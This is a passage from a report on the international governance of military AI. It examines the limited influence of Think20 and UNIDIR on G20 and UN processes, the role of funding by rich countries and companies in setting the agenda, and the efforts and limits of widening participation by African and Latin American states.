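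The G20 presidency receives the recommendations but has no duty to answer them. A think tank that wants a G20 government to adopt its idea still needs an official to argue for it in the working groups where governments draft their declarations. The annual change of host also makes this harder, because new organisers choose new themes and the officials who read last year's briefs have moved on.

Think20's influence on AI is harder to show than the commission's. The G20's best-known text on AI is the set of principles that ministers adopted in Japan in June 2019. The G20 drew them from a recommendation that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had adopted in May. The OECD had prepared it with its own expert group, which included officials, company staff and academics. If outside experts shaped the G20 principles, they probably did so mainly through the OECD. Similar language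 in a think tank's policy brief would be weak evidence of influence, because ministers already had the OECD's text.

### UNIDIR, between institute and institution

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) works as a think tank inside the UN. It describes itself in UNIDIR (2026) as a "voluntarily funded, autonomous institute within the United Nations", so it chooses its own research but depends on donors. At the 2018 Geneva talks, it sat with the European Union and the Red Cross, apart from the universities and campaign groups, and spoke in the opening debate. But it has no vote, and states don't have to follow its advice.

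UNIDIR's position gives it unusually early access to officials. Since before the first REAIM summit, it has advised the three countries that have hosted the summits, according to UNIDIR (2026). Two of its researchers, Yasmin Afina and Giacomo Persi Paoli, also advised the Global Commission. UNIDIR staff could therefore help write the commission's recommendations and then advise the governments that decided what to do with them. This overlap is efficient, but it also means that similar ideas in a UNIDIR paper, the commission's report and a summit text may have come from the same few people.

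UNIDIR held a conference on AI and security in Geneva on 18 and 19 June 2026, back to back with informal talks among states on military AI. Xiao Qian, Edelman and Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation, one of the dialogue's funders, gave a half-hour session on norms between the United States and China. The programme in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) shows that the ambassadors of France and South Korea and China's deputy representative for disarmament spoke later the same afternoon. A Russian diplomat also took part, but the programme lists no serving American official.

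The conference gave the Brookings and CISS teams an audience that their private meetings cannot reach. UNIDIR had already discussed the dialogue with CISS at the summit in A Coruña, as an example of confidence-building. A diplomat from a third country could learn from the session which American and Chinese definitions differ, and draft a UN text that avoids the disputed terms, though it is not known whether anyone has done so. Edelman noticed that other delegates wanted a larger role in such conversations. Many people at the conference told him and Ryan Hass that the talks between the two powers should be part of a global dialogue.

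### Who sets the agenda?

Germany paid for iPRAW, the Netherlands set up the Global Commission, and Microsoft co-sponsored UNIDIR's conference. This supports the objection that institutes funded by rich countries and companies decide which problems the rest of the world discusses. Edelman said that countries with few resources feel they are "receivers, not givers of the rules of AI".

The 2018 talks illustrate the imbalance. Nine of the 84 parties to the convention that took part were African. South Africa spoke for the African Group in the opening debate, while most European countries that spoke did so individually. The chair, an Indian ambassador, invited nine experts to speak on military uses of the technology. They came from institutions in Europe, the United States, Russia, India and Hong Kong, with none from Africa or Latin America.

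Industry funding raises a separate problem. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are writing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, with collaborators that include Microsoft and Hitachi America. Engineers at these companies know which rules would work in practice. But the companies may prefer guidelines that demand little of them, and a small delegation without technical staff may not notice what they leave out.

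Organisers have tried several ways to widen participation:

- The convention's sponsorship programme helps delegates from poorer countries to attend the talks on autonomous weapons.
- The Global Commission met in Southern Africa and the Middle East as well as in North America, East Asia and Europe, though not in Latin America.
- UNIDIR trains women diplomats in Geneva every year, publishes a database of national AI policies and has drafted guidelines for countries that want to write a military AI strategy, according to UNIDIR (2026).
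- Before the 2026 summit, UNIDIR ran consultations in several regions, and Kenya hosted the African ones.
- In June 2026 UNIDIR opened a centre for research and training on AI and security. Switzerland and Pakistan joined it in briefing other countries beforehand, as Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026) announced.

Kenya has made good use of these openings. Its defence ministry commented on the commission's drafts, its government endorsed the A Coruña text, and one of its officers presented the country's approach to national strategy at UNIDIR's conference. UNIDIR's report on the regional consultations covers how countries can check AI systems before buying them. This is a practical question for the many states that will import military AI but never develop it, and the consultations may have drawn attention to it.

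But most of these measures let people comment on agendas and drafts that others have prepared. Only four of the 45 states that endorsed the A Coruña text are African and three are Latin American, although the text recognises "existing asymmetries" between countries. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which covers civilian AI, is open to universities and non-governmental organisations, but they must apply for accreditation. According to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026), nobody may attend solely as an individual. An independent expert in a country without a well-connected institute could find it hard to attend.

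Greater expertise would not by itself give smaller states what they want. Many of them already have a clear position on autonomous weapons. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that proposed opening negotiations that November. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus and some of the strongest military powers, especially Russia, did not want binding rules.
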